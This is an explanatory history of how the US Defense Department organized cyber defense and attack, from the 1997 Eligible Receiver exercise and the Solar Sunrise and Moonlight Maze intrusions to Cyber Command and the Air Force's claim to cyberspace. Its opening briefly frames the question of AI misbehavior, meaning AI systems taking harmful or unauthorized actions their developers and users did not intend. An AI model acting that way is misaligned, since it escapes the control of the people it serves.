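# How the United States created Cyber Command and made cyberspace a military domain, and whether AI misbehavior could follow the same path

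## How the US military is organized, and who handled computer networks before 1998

United States Cyber Command is the military headquarters that directs American operations on computer networks. It defends the Defense Department's own systems, supports other commanders with operations in cyberspace, and helps defend the country from cyberattack. It is based at Fort Meade, Maryland, beside the National Security Agency (NSA), the department's agency for signals intelligence, meaning intelligence gathered from communications and electronic systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the command traces its origins to a few task forces in the late 1990s. By 2018 it had become a command of the highest rank. During those years the department also came to treat cyberspace as a domain, a place where the military operates, equal in status to land, sea, air and space.

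Large institutions usually fit a new problem into existing jobs instead of building something new for it. This costs less and threatens nobody's budget, and the existing staff often know most of what the work requires. The Defense Department handled computer networks this way for about 25 years before it created new organizations for them.

The same question now arises over AI misbehavior, in which an AI system takes harmful or unauthorized actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. Misuse is different because a person intends the harm and uses the AI system to cause it.

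Since September 2025, the Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War, a secondary name authorized by an executive order.

### Services, commands and agencies

The department goes back to the National Security Act of 1947. President Truman had argued after the Second World War that land, sea and air forces needed a single direction, and the law was meant to provide it. The department now has more than 2.8 million servicemembers and civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on it. Its most important feature is that the organizations that raise forces are separate from those that use them.

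The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and, since 2019, the Space Force recruit, train and equip personnel, but they do not command most operations. Eleven combatant commands do that, each a joint headquarters that draws on several services and is responsible for a region or a function. Seven cover regions, including Space Command, whose region begins 100 kilometers above sea level. The other four cover functions: special operations, transport, strategic forces and cyberspace.

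So a soldier is under two lines of authority, both described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on command of the military. The soldier permanently belongs to the Department of the Army, which prepares him or her for duty. Orders for an operation come through the other line, from the President to the Secretary of Defense to a four-star combatant commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service chiefs, do not command any forces, though their chairman may pass orders along.

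The division of authority between the services and the combatant commanders used to be less clear. An attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran failed in 1980, and the deployment of Marines to Beirut in 1983 also went badly. Some observers blamed confusion over who was in charge. Congress settled the matter in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, and the military later had to fit computer networks into that arrangement.

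Computer networks fit awkwardly into this structure. The services supply combatant commands with people, a process the military calls force generation. The Army exists to produce soldiers for fighting on land, but in 1998 no service existed mainly to produce specialists in computer networks. Each service had some of these specialists, but it also had other priorities.

The law allows the Secretary of Defense to create a defense agency when several military departments need the same supply or service and a common provider would do the job better or more cheaply. The department has 20 of these agencies, including NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (January 2025) lists both among the eight "combat support agencies", whose readiness for war the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must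 report on. An agency director provides a service to commanders but does not ordinarily direct military campaigns.

### From task force to combatant command

Joint headquarters come in three ranks, and the rules for creating them explain much about how Cyber Command was created. *Unified Action Armed Forces (UNAAF)*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's basic doctrine on the subject, sets out those rules. General John Shalikashvili signed it as chairman in the mid-1990s.

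A joint task force is the easiest to create. The Secretary of Defense, a combatant commander or the head of an existing task force can set one up. It suits a mission with a specific, limited objective, and the proper authority dissolves it once it has achieved its purpose or is no longer needed. A sub-unified command is for continuing operations. A combatant commander establishes it with the secretary's authorization, and it stays under that commander.

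Only the President, acting through the secretary, can establish a full combatant command. The doctrine gives two grounds, either of which is normally enough. One is a broad, continuing mission that requires significant forces from at least two military departments and a single strategic direction. The other is that such forces face some mix of a large, complex operation that needs tight control, scarce supplies that everyone must share, and a region or function so large that one person must be responsible for it.

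The rank of a headquarters therefore roughly reflects how lasting and important the department believes a problem to be. It also determines what the commander can do. UNAAF reserves certain powers for combatant commanders, including a say in the budget process, authority over logistics and the management of relations with defense agencies. The head of a task force or sub-unified command normally has "operational control", which is enough to organize forces and give them orders, but depends on the parent command for the rest. A task force led the work on computer networks from 1998, followed by a sub-unified command from 2010 and a combatant command from 2018.

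### Attack, defense and exploitation

The military long divided its work on computer networks into attack, defense, and exploitation. Network attack means disrupting an opponent's computers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (1998) defines it to include anything from temporarily denying access to information or computers to destroying them. Network defense means protecting one's own systems by keeping them running, keeping their contents secret and unaltered, detecting intruders, and restoring service after a break-in. Network exploitation means collecting intelligence from an opponent's network, preferably for years and without the opponent finding out.

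Attack and exploitation involve mostly the same work, though they look different from the outside. An intruder has to learn how the target network is laid out, then find a software flaw or a working password and use it to get in. Usually the intruder must next gain administrator privileges and set up a way to return unnoticed. The intruder can then copy the files or erase them, and only the last few commands may differ.

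There are exceptions. An attacker can knock a public server offline by flooding it with traffic, without getting in, though this crude method does little against a closed military network. Destroying a particular piece of equipment may take special software that a spy would never need, but the specialist who writes it still cannot use it until somebody has obtained access.

An organization that already collects intelligence from a foreign network thus has most of what it needs to attack that network. In the United States, that organization was NSA. But NSA had a reason to hold back, because an attack tends to end the access it depends on. The victim notices, looks for the hole and closes it, and the intelligence stops. Somebody has to judge whether the damage is worth more than the lost intelligence, and an intelligence officer and a commander fighting a war are likely to judge differently.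 A defender who finds an intruder, meanwhile, often cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to destroy.

### Title 10 and Title 50

American law sharply separates the military and intelligence sides of this shared activity. The US Code, the compilation of federal statutes, is divided into numbered titles. Title 10 governs the armed forces, and Title 50 contains much of the law on intelligence. Wall (2011), in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, explains that officials use "Title 10" as shorthand for the Defense Department and military operations, and "Title 50" for intelligence agencies, their activities and covert action.

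Whether an operation is classed as military or as covert action mostly determines who authorizes it, which members of Congress hear about it, and when. Orders for a military operation come down the military chain of command. If the operation is secret, the Defense Department generally tells the armed services committees after it has begun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. Covert action means trying to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. It generally requires a written finding by the President and advance notice to the intelligence committees.

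The Congressional Research Service (2019) describes exceptions to the definition of covert action. One is intelligence collection, so copying a foreign ministry's files is an intelligence activity but not a covert action. Another is "traditional military activities", which allows the armed forces to do some things in secret that closely resemble covert action without following the procedure for it. In the 1990s, it was not obvious whether sabotaging a computer could count as a traditional military activity, because the armed forces had little history of doing it.

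The same physical activity can fall under either Title 10 or Title 50. Navy SEALs killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, and Leon Panetta, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), called the raid a "Title 50" operation under his command. Chesney (2012), in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*, remarks that this must have confused some observers, because the SEALs belonged to a military command. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, had told the Senate in 2006 that military and CIA work under the two titles might be "indistinguishable to the naked eye", even though their authority came from different places. He was talking about activities on the ground. The resemblance is even closer on a network, where the same foothold serves both military and intelligence purposes.

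Wall thinks the debate rests on a confusion. The two titles support each other rather than exclude each other, he argues, because the Secretary of Defense has substantial powers under both. He thinks the actual dispute is over which congressional committees should have oversight. Wall had been a legal adviser to special operations forces and favors wide military authority, and a member of an intelligence committee might reasonably answer that oversight is important. But Wall is right about the secretary's double role. NSA, for example, is a Defense Department agency whose main business is intelligence.

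None of this settled which set of rules applied on a given day to an officer with access to a foreign network. In a 2009 interview that Wall quotes, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, asked whether the commander of Cyber Command would "get to pick and choose" between the two kinds of authority. The question mattered because the same officer was also to run NSA.

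### Who did the work before 1998

U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* dates the first efforts at comprehensive military computer security to 1972. It says hackers, attempted espionage, equipment failures and even movies made the need clear in the 1980s and 1990s. By 1995 defense leaders were publicly admitting that outsiders could attack their networks remotely.

The department gave each part of the problem to whichever organization already did something similar. NSA had spent the Cold War intercepting foreign communications, and foreign computer networks were another place to find them. It also supplied security technology to the rest of the defense establishment and looked for weaknesses in American systems. DISA ran the shared networks and was responsible for protecting them. The Defense Intelligence Agency, with DISA's help, was responsible for warning of attacks. The services trained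 their own specialists, and every part of the department was supposed to manage the risks to its own systems. The Joint Chiefs' information operations doctrine of October 1998 includes all of these duties and gives a fair picture of the arrangement at the end of the period.

Attack was the smallest part of the military's work on computer networks. Combatant commanders were responsible for planning it, and their staffs included cells for "command and control warfare", which meant crippling an enemy's ability to direct its forces. The cells' listed tools were psychological operations, deception, operational secrecy, electronic warfare and physical destruction. The list covered computers only through a reference to "other less traditional methods". When the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to turn these cells into broader ones for information operations, they said such operations "could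 include" network attack. The practice may have been less tentative than this wording, because the doctrine put some responsibilities in a classified appendix.

There were sensible reasons for keeping these people apart. Those who spied on foreign networks wanted above all to go unnoticed. Those who ran military networks wanted to keep them working, and would rather close a security hole than leave it open to study who came through it. Attack planners wanted a specific effect at a specific time. The three groups also had different training and legal authorities, and much of what NSA knew was too secret to share widely. In 1990, a proposal to put them all under one commander would have seemed a bit strange.

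No one below the Secretary of Defense had authority over NSA, DISA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the services together. The 1998 doctrine repeatedly directs them to coordinate with one another. Under the rules in UNAAF, however, even an officer with formal "coordinating authority" can make the others consult but cannot make them agree. If an intruder passed through Army, Navy and DISA systems in one night, no operational commander could give orders to all three organizations. The task force that the department created in 1998 was a first attempt to provide such a commander, but only for network defense.

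## The first task forces, 1995 to 2005

### The warnings of 1995 and 1996

For at least three years before it created that task force, the Defense Department received warnings that outsiders could attack its networks. In 1995 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the government, ran a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through an imaginary crisis. RAND concluded that pipelines and power grids depended so heavily on computer networks that a country with a much weaker military could attack them, and that the American homeland might no longer be a sanctuary. *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, by the historian Michael Warner, describes this exercise and two warnings from 1996. Congressional auditors wrote that attackers could disrupt military operations by corrupting sensitive information or cutting off communications and power. The Defense Science Board, a panel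 of outside experts that advises the department, warned of a "tunnel of vulnerability" because the department had linked its systems to networks that it did not control and millions of strangers used.

The Defense Science Board also recommended more than 50 actions and about $3 billion of spending over five years, beginning with a single office accountable for all of the department's information warfare. A year later, nobody was in charge of even the defensive side. Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs had classified network attack and defense as "information operations", which grouped computer specialists with experts in psychological warfare and electronic jamming. Warner calls those other missions only tangentially related to network operations.

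The reports probably changed little because they described things that had not happened yet. A commander could agree with them and still see no reason to give up money or authority that year. The main recommendation was also circular, because the department needed an official with enough authority to push the other changes through and did not have one.

### Eligible Receiver 97

Eligible Receiver was a series of exercises that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs used to test how well the military planned for and handled a crisis. The 1997 exercise, held without notice from 9 to 13 June, was the first large one about an attack on information systems. An NSA "red team", a group that plays the enemy, carried out the attack. Martelle (2018) explains in *Eligible Receiver 97* that the team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies toward those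 countries. The team used ordinary commercial equipment and hacking tools that anyone could find on the internet.

According to the slides in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, the red team simulated attacks on power and emergency telephone systems in nine places, from Oahu to Norfolk, based on weaknesses that planners had identified in real systems. It carried out real attacks on the military, with the National Military Command Center, the Defense Logistics Agency and four combatant commands as priority targets. The team got into many of the Defense Department's computers, and its methods included changing and removing data, interrupting email and disrupting telephone service.

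The exercise also had a physical side, which became public only about two decades later. Participants playing North Korean special forces and their Iranian partners hijacked a ship at sea. In the scenario, attackers took four civilians hostage at satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii. Commanders had to deal with terrorism and a possible war in Korea while their communications were failing.

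Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said afterwards that his side had the defenders "on the run" by the third day and had used only about 30 percent of what it could have. Abernethy and the red team's leader, Captain Michael Sare, later campaigned to declassify the exercise because they wanted it to serve as a warning, so they had some reason to stress how badly it went. But the Joint Chiefs also found that the military had little ability to detect an attack or judge how serious it was, could not easily tell who was responsible, and made decisions too slowly.

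The most important finding for what followed was that the department had no structure or process for coordinating its defense. During the exercise the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman, took charge by default. Air Force Magazine (1999) pointed out that it could not legally have done so in a real conflict, and that no command's mission covered this kind of attack. Marine Major General Byron noticed that officials also had trouble distinguishing a crime from a military attack, and therefore deciding whether soldiers or law enforcement should respond.

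### Solar Sunrise

Eight months later the department faced real intruders. Between 1 and 26 February 1998, they broke into unclassified military computers at bases from Maryland to Okinawa, in a case investigators named Solar Sunrise. They used nearly the same method each time. They probed a server for a well-known flaw in Solaris, a widely used operating system, used the flaw to get in, planted a program that gathered data, and came back later to collect the data. They obtained many network passwords this way.

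The attack looked worse than ordinary hacking because it came as the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Investigators traced part of the intruders' route to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute at George Washington University, Emirnet was one of the few internet gateways into Iraq. The intruders reached no classified systems, but George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told the Senate that they had got into logistics, administration and accounting systems, which the military needed to deploy forces abroad. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called the attack the most organized and systematic that the Pentagon had seen.

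The culprits were two 16-year-old boys in Cloverdale, California, and an older teenager in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum, who guided them and called himself "The Analyzer". According to an FBI record, agents searched the boys' homes on 25 February and interviewed them in front of their parents. Both boys confessed, and one said they had done it "for the power".

The Pentagon suspected an Iraqi attack but was not firmly convinced of one. In DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, a military news report, Hamre said officials concluded after about a week that they were probably dealing with hackers, though they could not be sure because the trail led overseas. The Joint Chiefs' slides also rank hackers as the most likely explanation and a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case. The intruders hid their origin by passing through a chain of computers, and American law limited how far investigators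 could follow them without a court's permission. Investigators sought nine court orders, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*.

The break-ins were also preventable. The military had warned its administrators about the Solaris flaw in December and told them to fix it, but many had not. Nobody could give orders to every network, so in practice administrators could treat such a warning more like advice.

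"Everything we learned in Eligible Receiver, we relearned in Solar Sunrise," Hamre said. According to an official history by JTF-GNO, a later successor to the first task force, no one took charge in both cases. The FBI was just setting up its National Infrastructure Protection Center, and Michael Vatis, the center's first director, credits it with coordinating the agencies and bringing the investigation to a fast conclusion. But nobody had similar control over the military's own response.

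The Joint Chiefs ordered a new organization in July 1998, 13 months after the exercise and five months after Solar Sunrise. The exercise alone had evidently not been enough to prompt this. Until then, a small response cell on the Joint Staff had handled major incidents, but it had neither the people nor the legal authority to run a defense. Solar Sunrise made that arrangement harder to justify, because if two teenagers could cause this much trouble with a known flaw, a hostile government could presumably do more.

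### Moonlight Maze

A more serious intrusion was already under way. In 1998 network administrators noticed somebody copying sensitive but unclassified files from government systems. Investigators called the case Moonlight Maze. An FBI memo from December 1998 describes one route, which appeared to begin in Russia, pass through the University of Cincinnati and end at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The Denver newspaper Westword later reported, from declassified documents, that the earliest known break-in was to a computer at the Colorado School of Mines in 1996.

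Officials disagreed in public about who was behind the intrusions. In 1999 Newsweek's *We're in the Middle of a Cyberwar* quoted Pentagon officials who said flatly that they were a Russian state intelligence operation. The headline came from a remark by Hamre to colleagues. In Nextgov's *Russia hacking stories refuted* (1999), other Pentagon officials rejected the claim and denied that the intruders had compromised military secrets. An FBI memo of April 1999 discusses sending investigators to Moscow to ask for help finding the culprits. *Threats to the Nets* (Sirak, 2001) reported that the question was still unresolved two years later. The Russian government had replied that the telephone numbers Washington gave it did not work, and denied knowing anything about the attacks. A much later Westword article treats Russia's responsibility as confirmed.

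Moonlight Maze probably had little to do with the decision to create a task force, because the Joint Chiefs made that decision before investigators understood the case. It later served as evidence that the department faced more serious adversaries than teenagers. The new organization was designed to take charge during an attack, which made it a poor match for an intruder who spent years quietly copying files.

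### Four ways to put somebody in charge

DISA was the obvious candidate to defend the networks, since it already had a round-the-clock operations center. But it had no authority over the services, so it could ask the Navy, for example, to disconnect a compromised system but could not order it to.

A combatant command would have had the authority, but the Joint Chiefs would first have had to choose one. No command's existing mission covered the defense of every military network, and JTF-GNO's history says that settling all the issues this raised would have taken too long.

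The services' operations deputies, senior officers who advise the Joint Chiefs, preferred a third option, which was to expand the Joint Command and Control Warfare Center at Lackland Air Force Base, near San Antonio, Texas. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that the chiefs chose a task force at DISA instead. They probably rejected the Texas center because it was far from Washington. According to the official history, the task force was put in Washington because DISA's operations center was there and because senior leaders, NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI's new center were close by.

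A joint task force would have a commander who could give orders, and the secretary could create one quickly. But task forces are meant to be temporary, and the threat to computer networks was not going away. The chiefs knew they would eventually have to put the work under a combatant command. On 23 July 1998 they decided to create the task force anyway and decide later where to put it permanently.

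The task force's first intelligence chief recalls on the website CTOvision that the Air Force "really really wanted" the task force to report to it, so that it could lead all of the Defense Department's work in cyberspace. The other services did not want the task force for themselves, but they refused to let the Air Force tell them what to do on their own networks. The task force therefore began under the Secretary of Defense.

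### The Navy objects

The secretary wanted the organization running by the end of December, and officials spent much of the autumn bargaining over its charter. Jay Healey, an Air Force captain who worked on the plans, recorded the dispute in two sets of notes that October. The Navy had two main complaints.

One was that the task force would gain authority over other people's networks automatically. The military was introducing a scale of alert levels for its networks, known as information conditions or INFOCONs, modeled on the scale it used for war. It ran from Normal through Alpha, Bravo and Charlie to Delta. Under the draft rules, once the level reached Bravo, the task force could give orders to the units that each service had assigned to network defense. Bravo was a low threshold, which the slides in Healey's *CND-JTF Update* define as heavy probing or scanning of a particular part of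 the department, or attacks that did not affect operations. According to the same slides, the Navy "resisted any JTF directive authority". Its concern was reasonable, because an order to close a connection could protect the network but interfere with the attacked force's other work.

The other complaint was about who would run the task force. Major General John Campbell, an Air Force fighter pilot, was to command it, and the nominee for deputy, Colonel Walter Rhoads, was also from the Air Force. The Navy rejected the charter and proposed that the top two officers come from different services. Healey (1998), in *Bullet Background Paper on Computer Network Defense-Joint Task Force (CND-JTF)*, called such personnel questions some of the "most rancorous" in the working group. The Navy largely prevailed on this point when Captain Robert West, a naval aviator, became deputy commander in January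 1999.

Others also wanted to protect their authority. The combatant commanders saw the task force's orders about their networks as meddling, so the draft gave it only coordinating authority over their defenses, though Healey thought the charter contained a loophole for rare cases. The intelligence agencies also kept control of their networks. Lawyers argued over which kind of lawyer the task force should have, and investigators argued over which investigators it should work with. People also disagreed about whether the staff should be mainly computer specialists or "operators" such as pilots and combat officers. The operators won, with 10 of 19 posts in one draft, and relied on DISA for much of the technical knowledge.

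These papers come from the Air Force, which stood to gain from a strong task force under an Air Force general. A Navy account of the same meetings might have been different. By March 1999, however, the Army, Navy and Marines all supported the task force, according to *Talking Paper on Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense* (Healey, 1999).

A less noticed compromise may have done more harm. Working group members from DISA and the Joint Staff's communications branch wanted the task force to test networks for weaknesses and help secure them before anyone attacked. The services strongly resisted, and Healey agreed with them that this work was not part of the task force's "warfighting role". Yet Solar Sunrise had succeeded because administrators had not installed a known fix. The department was creating an organization that would lead the response to such an attack but play a smaller part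 in preventing it.

### From Space Command to Strategic Command

Secretary of Defense William Cohen signed the charter on 4 December 1998, and Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense (JTF-CND) opened on 30 December with a planned staff of 24 and offices at DISA. Campbell was also DISA's vice director, so the task force could use the agency's technicians without hiring its own. "We don't fix the computers; we look at the operational side," its chief of operations, Colonel Larry Frank, told Route Fifty in *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999). He said the task force added "command authority" to DISA. In its first year, the task force dealt with the Melissa email virus, prepared for computer failures at the turn of the millennium and strengthened network defenses during NATO's operations in the Balkans.

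The task force got its combatant command on 1 October 1999, when it moved under Space Command. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called this "a logical fit" because Space Command had a global outlook and many people who knew computers and communications. Space Command had also lobbied hard for the job. The task force stayed at DISA, more than a thousand miles from Space Command's headquarters in Colorado. Network defense was now one of a combatant command's official missions, so the Joint Staff would no longer need to step in during another Eligible Receiver.

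The department next gave Space Command the mission of network attack. Sirak, writing in 2001, reports that the command received the mission on 1 October 2000 and that the task force took it on in April 2001, when it was renamed Joint Task Force-Computer Network Operations (JTF-CNO). Healey's paper of March 1999 shows that the military was already planning to add attack in October 2000, though under the name Joint Task Force-Information Support. These documents explain most of the differences among other accounts. Warner dates the merger of attack and defense to 2000, and JTF-GNO's history uses October 2000 in a heading and 1 April 2001 in the text. The National Security Archive dates the new name to the end of 1999, which is too early. April 2001 is the best date for the task force.

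Adding attack was a large change for the task force. According to a US Air Force briefing, *JTF Computer Network Defense*, its original rule was that it would "not initiate offensive action". The staff now had to work out who could authorize an attack, who would control it and how to turn software into a usable weapon. Lieutenant General Edward Anderson, Space Command's deputy commander, said they were "starting from a blank sheet of paper". The task force had begun with about 25 people, and in 2001 the plan was for it to have 145.

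By 2001, four years after Eligible Receiver, the department had somebody to take charge of an attack, but it was still badly exposed. In a study that Sirak describes, the Defense Science Board concluded that year that the Pentagon could not defend itself against an information attack by a sophisticated country. NSA red teams had secretly staged mock attacks on military networks for several years, using known tools, and about 99 percent had gone unnoticed.

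In October 2002 Space Command became part of Strategic Command in Nebraska, and the task force went with it. By then the task force had more than 100 people and its own command center at DISA. It now reported to a commander who was also responsible for nuclear forces and, soon after, missile defense.

### Fighting the net

Donald Rumsfeld, who became Secretary of Defense in 2001, set out a new approach in his *Information Operations Roadmap* of October 2003. The department classified it and released a redacted version three years later. Warner quotes its central idea, that the department would "fight the net" as it would a weapons system.

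The phrase uses "fight" as sailors do when they "fight" a ship, meaning that they keep using it in battle while the enemy is damaging it. If water floods one compartment, the crew seals it off and carries on. Rumsfeld wanted networks with several layers of defense that could lose some functions under attack without collapsing, and commanders who would keep them working throughout. An ordinary administrator might sensibly respond to an intruder by disconnecting the system, but a commander who needs that system to move fuel or ammunition may prefer to keep it running with the intruder still inside.

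The military had already learned this from its own mistakes. Under the first version of the INFOCON system, operators defended networks by shutting them down, which stopped the attackers but also cut off the American forces who depended on those networks. Lieutenant Colonel John Pericas of Space Command described the result to Sirak as a "self-denial-of-service". By 2001 Space Command was revising the rules to keep everyone connected. That year the Defense Science Board also argued that the Defense Department's global network was a weapon system and that the department should treat it as one. Rumsfeld officially backed a view that was already spreading, and in 2004 the Joint Chiefs went further by listing cyberspace among the domains in which the military operates.

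Treating the networks as a weapon rather than a utility meant that they needed a commander, not just a competent provider. Warner writes that Rumsfeld and the department concluded that only military units had the training, equipment and people to run the defense continuously and worldwide. The analogy with a ship does not quite prove this, because DISA's staff, many of them civilians, knew the networks better than most combat officers did, and the department soon put its defensive unit under DISA's director.

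### Attack and defense separate

In August 2003, Admiral James Ellis, the commander of Strategic Command, began to split up the combined task force by moving network attack to a new Network Attack Support Staff at Fort Meade, beside NSA. In June 2004, on Rumsfeld's instructions, the defensive side became Joint Task Force-Global Network Operations (JTF-GNO). It absorbed DISA's network operations center, the department's computer emergency response team and a center that supported satellite communications. Lieutenant General Harry Raduege became its commander while remaining director of DISA.

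General James Cartwright took over Strategic Command that summer and replaced the attack staff with the Joint Functional Component Command-Network Warfare (JFCC-NW), under the director of NSA. Warner dates the new unit to 2004, but JTF-GNO's history says only that Cartwright began the reorganization soon after his confirmation in July of that year, so the unit may not have started work until 2005. FCW's *The 20-year climb to an elevated CyberCom*, a retrospective by a former insider, dates the split to 2002, but the task force was still undivided when it moved to Strategic Command that year.

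| Unit | Years | Parent | Mission | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTF-CND | 1998–2001 | Secretary of Defense, then Space Command from October 1999 | Defense | Maj. Gen. John Campbell, then Maj. Gen. J. David Bryan |
| JTF-CNO | 2001–2004 | Space Command, then Strategic Command from October 2002 | Defense and attack (attack moved out in August 2003) | Maj. Gen. J. David Bryan |
| JTF-GNO | 2004–2010 | Strategic Command | Operating and defending networks | Director of DISA |
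| JFCC-NW | 2004 or 2005–2010 | Strategic Command | Attack | Director of NSA |

The new arrangement gave one three-star general both the task force's authority and DISA's technicians and equipment. The people who ran the shared networks now answered to the general responsible for defending them.

The attack unit gained even more from its partner, because NSA already had the skills and access an attacker needs. FCW gives this overlap between spying and attack as the reason for putting one officer in charge of both. A separate attack organization would have had to build its own version of NSA, at great expense, and might have accidentally interfered with the agency's operations.

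The drawback was that attackers and defenders no longer shared a headquarters. People who break into networks know what defenders tend to overlook, and only NSA could compare an intrusion with intercepted foreign communications. NSA experts had helped the defensive task force since its early days and continued to do so after the split. But the defenders now worked for DISA's director in Arlington, Virginia, and the attackers for NSA's director at Fort Meade, on the other side of Washington. Both directors also had large agencies to run. If they disagreed, for instance over whether to expel an intruder or watch him, the lowest-ranking officer with authority over both units was the head of Strategic Command in Nebraska.

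At the ceremony that closed JTF-GNO in September 2010, General Kevin Chilton, then the head of Strategic Command, said that command and control had not been "as tight as it needed to be" and that the missions clearly "needed to come together". Chilton was explaining a decision the department had already made. The case for separating them had been reasonable in 2004, when both units were small and needed help from a larger agency. Cyber Command took over both units in 2010.

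## Declaring cyberspace a military domain, 2004 to 2013

While the Defense Department was rearranging these units, it also changed how it described their work. In the 1990s it treated network attack and defense as one of several ways to gain an advantage over an enemy through information. By 2013 the Joint Chiefs had a separate doctrine manual for cyberspace and treated it as a place where forces operate. This mattered because the armed services are organized around the places where they fight.

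### One tool of information operations

The older description was "information operations", under which the Joint Chiefs had put network attack and defense in 1996. *Cyberspace Domain* (Kelley, 2008), a paper for the Army War College, lists the five core activities of information operations: psychological operations, deception, operations security (keeping one's own plans secret), electronic warfare and computer network operations.

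These activities were all meant to affect what an enemy knew and decided, while protecting the same things on one's own side. Dropping leaflets, jamming a radar and corrupting a database could all confuse an enemy commander, so it made some sense for one planning staff to choose among them.

The grouping suited a military campaign against a known enemy, but it fitted daily network defense badly. Defenders had to keep the department's supply systems running against intruders from anywhere, all year round, rather than influence a particular commander. The work also required different skills, since an expert in leaflets was not trained to find a stolen password on a server. An information operations cell was a planning staff that ran no networks and had no computer specialists of its own to deploy.

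The terminology was also inconsistent. Kelley, an Army colonel, complained that in 2008 officers were still using "information environment", "information operations" and "cyberspace domain" interchangeably, often with conflicting meanings.

### From information to cyberspace

The first new domain the Joint Chiefs proposed was information. The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain* traces the term "domain" to *Joint Vision 2020*, a 2000 statement of the military's aims. Until then, officers had called land, sea, air and space "dimensions". According to Kelley, the Joint Chiefs' main manual on operations listed information as a fifth domain in 2001. This started an intense argument that nobody won, and a later edition called information an "environment" instead. An information domain would have been hard to command, because information is also in radio broadcasts, newspapers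 and people's heads.

Cyberspace was a narrower idea. In the 2004 National Military Strategy, the Joint Chiefs wrote that American forces must be able to operate in "the air, land, sea, space and cyberspace domains". Warner takes this to mean that networks had become a place where states could use force to coerce each other. He concedes that this may now look premature for 2004. The military's dictionary still defined cyberspace as a "notional environment" in which computers exchanged digitized information, a definition that gave little basis for assigning forces to it.

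The Joint Chiefs offered a more concrete definition in *The National Military Strategy for Cyberspace Operations* (2006), a secret document that the government later released in part. The department had asked for a plan to secure cyberspace, but the chairman, General Peter Pace, had it expanded to cover every kind of military operation there. The strategy defined cyberspace as a domain "characterized by the use of electronics and the electromagnetic spectrum" to store, change and exchange data through networked systems and their physical infrastructure. The Joint Chiefs acknowledged that the main operations manual still recognized only four domains, but thought that calling cyberspace a domain would help them work out its place in military operations.

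They acknowledged that cyberspace was very different from the other domains. People built it and have to keep maintaining it. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami had destroyed some of it along with the communications equipment on the ground. It also changes constantly, so a target that is vulnerable today may have new defenses tomorrow, and a careless change to a friendly network can make that network vulnerable.

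The strategy's best argument for a single commander is its remark, about vulnerabilities, that "a risk accepted by one is a risk assumed by all". In 1998 the Navy had resisted letting a task force give orders about Navy networks. But if an intruder can reach the Army's systems through a badly maintained Navy server, the Navy is putting the Army at risk too.

Network operations had been one tool of information operations, but the strategy reversed this hierarchy and made information operations one of five main ways to gain superiority in cyberspace. Physical force was another. Bombing a telephone exchange could therefore count as part of a cyberspace campaign, because operations were classified by the place they affected, not by technique.

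In May 2008, Deputy Secretary of Defense Gordon England issued a formal definition of cyberspace for the whole department. It defined cyberspace as a global domain within the information environment, consisting of interdependent networks of information technology, including the internet, telecommunications networks, computer systems and the processors embedded in other equipment. This was a compromise, since it called cyberspace a domain but placed it inside the "environment" that the doctrine writers had settled on for information. The definition also left out the electromagnetic spectrum, and this narrower scope did not help the Air Force.

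### The Air Force's claim

The Air Force had moved faster than anyone else. It declared cyberspace an official Air Force domain in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 5 December of that year it adopted a new mission statement. A 2006 Air Force speech, *Cyberspace as a Domain In which the Air Force Flies and Fights*, gives the wording as "to fly and fight in Air, Space and Cyberspace".

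The Air Force then started to build a command. In a study of how airmen might fight in cyberspace, Convertino, DeMattei and Knierim write that the service designated its Eighth Air Force as the new Cyber Command on 6 September 2006. Butler's *Refocusing Cyber Warfare Thought* (2013) dates the provisional command to November 2006, when the Air Force announced it publicly. A provisional headquarters opened in September 2007 at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and the permanent one was due to open in October 2008.

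The planned Air Force command was to be a "major command", the highest level of organization within the service. It would have recruited, trained and equipped airmen for cyberspace, but without a combatant command's authority over the other services. Those services still had reason to be suspicious, because the Air Force had also wanted to lead the Defense Department's network defense in 1998.

Lani Kass, who directed the Air Force's task force on cyberspace, insists in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in the Third Domain* that "cyberspace is a warfighting domain," not a mission or a method, and not just about computers. The distinction was important because every service can carry out a mission such as reconnaissance with its own units, whereas a domain usually has one service that considers it home. Airmen had once used much the same reasoning to separate from the Army, arguing that the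 air was a distinct place of war and needed its own specialists.

The 2006 definition suited the Air Force because it included the electromagnetic spectrum. The Air Force had decades of experience with radar, radio links and jamming, which all use the spectrum. The strategic vision of the planned Air Force Cyber Command opens by quoting the definition in full.

Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne denied that his service was trying to take over. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wynne Raises Cyber Battle Flag*, he says the duty is joint and does not mean "control" of cyberspace. He compares freedom of cyberspace to freedom of the seas. The Air Force had already put cyberspace in its mission statement, which may have made his denial less reassuring to the Army and Navy.

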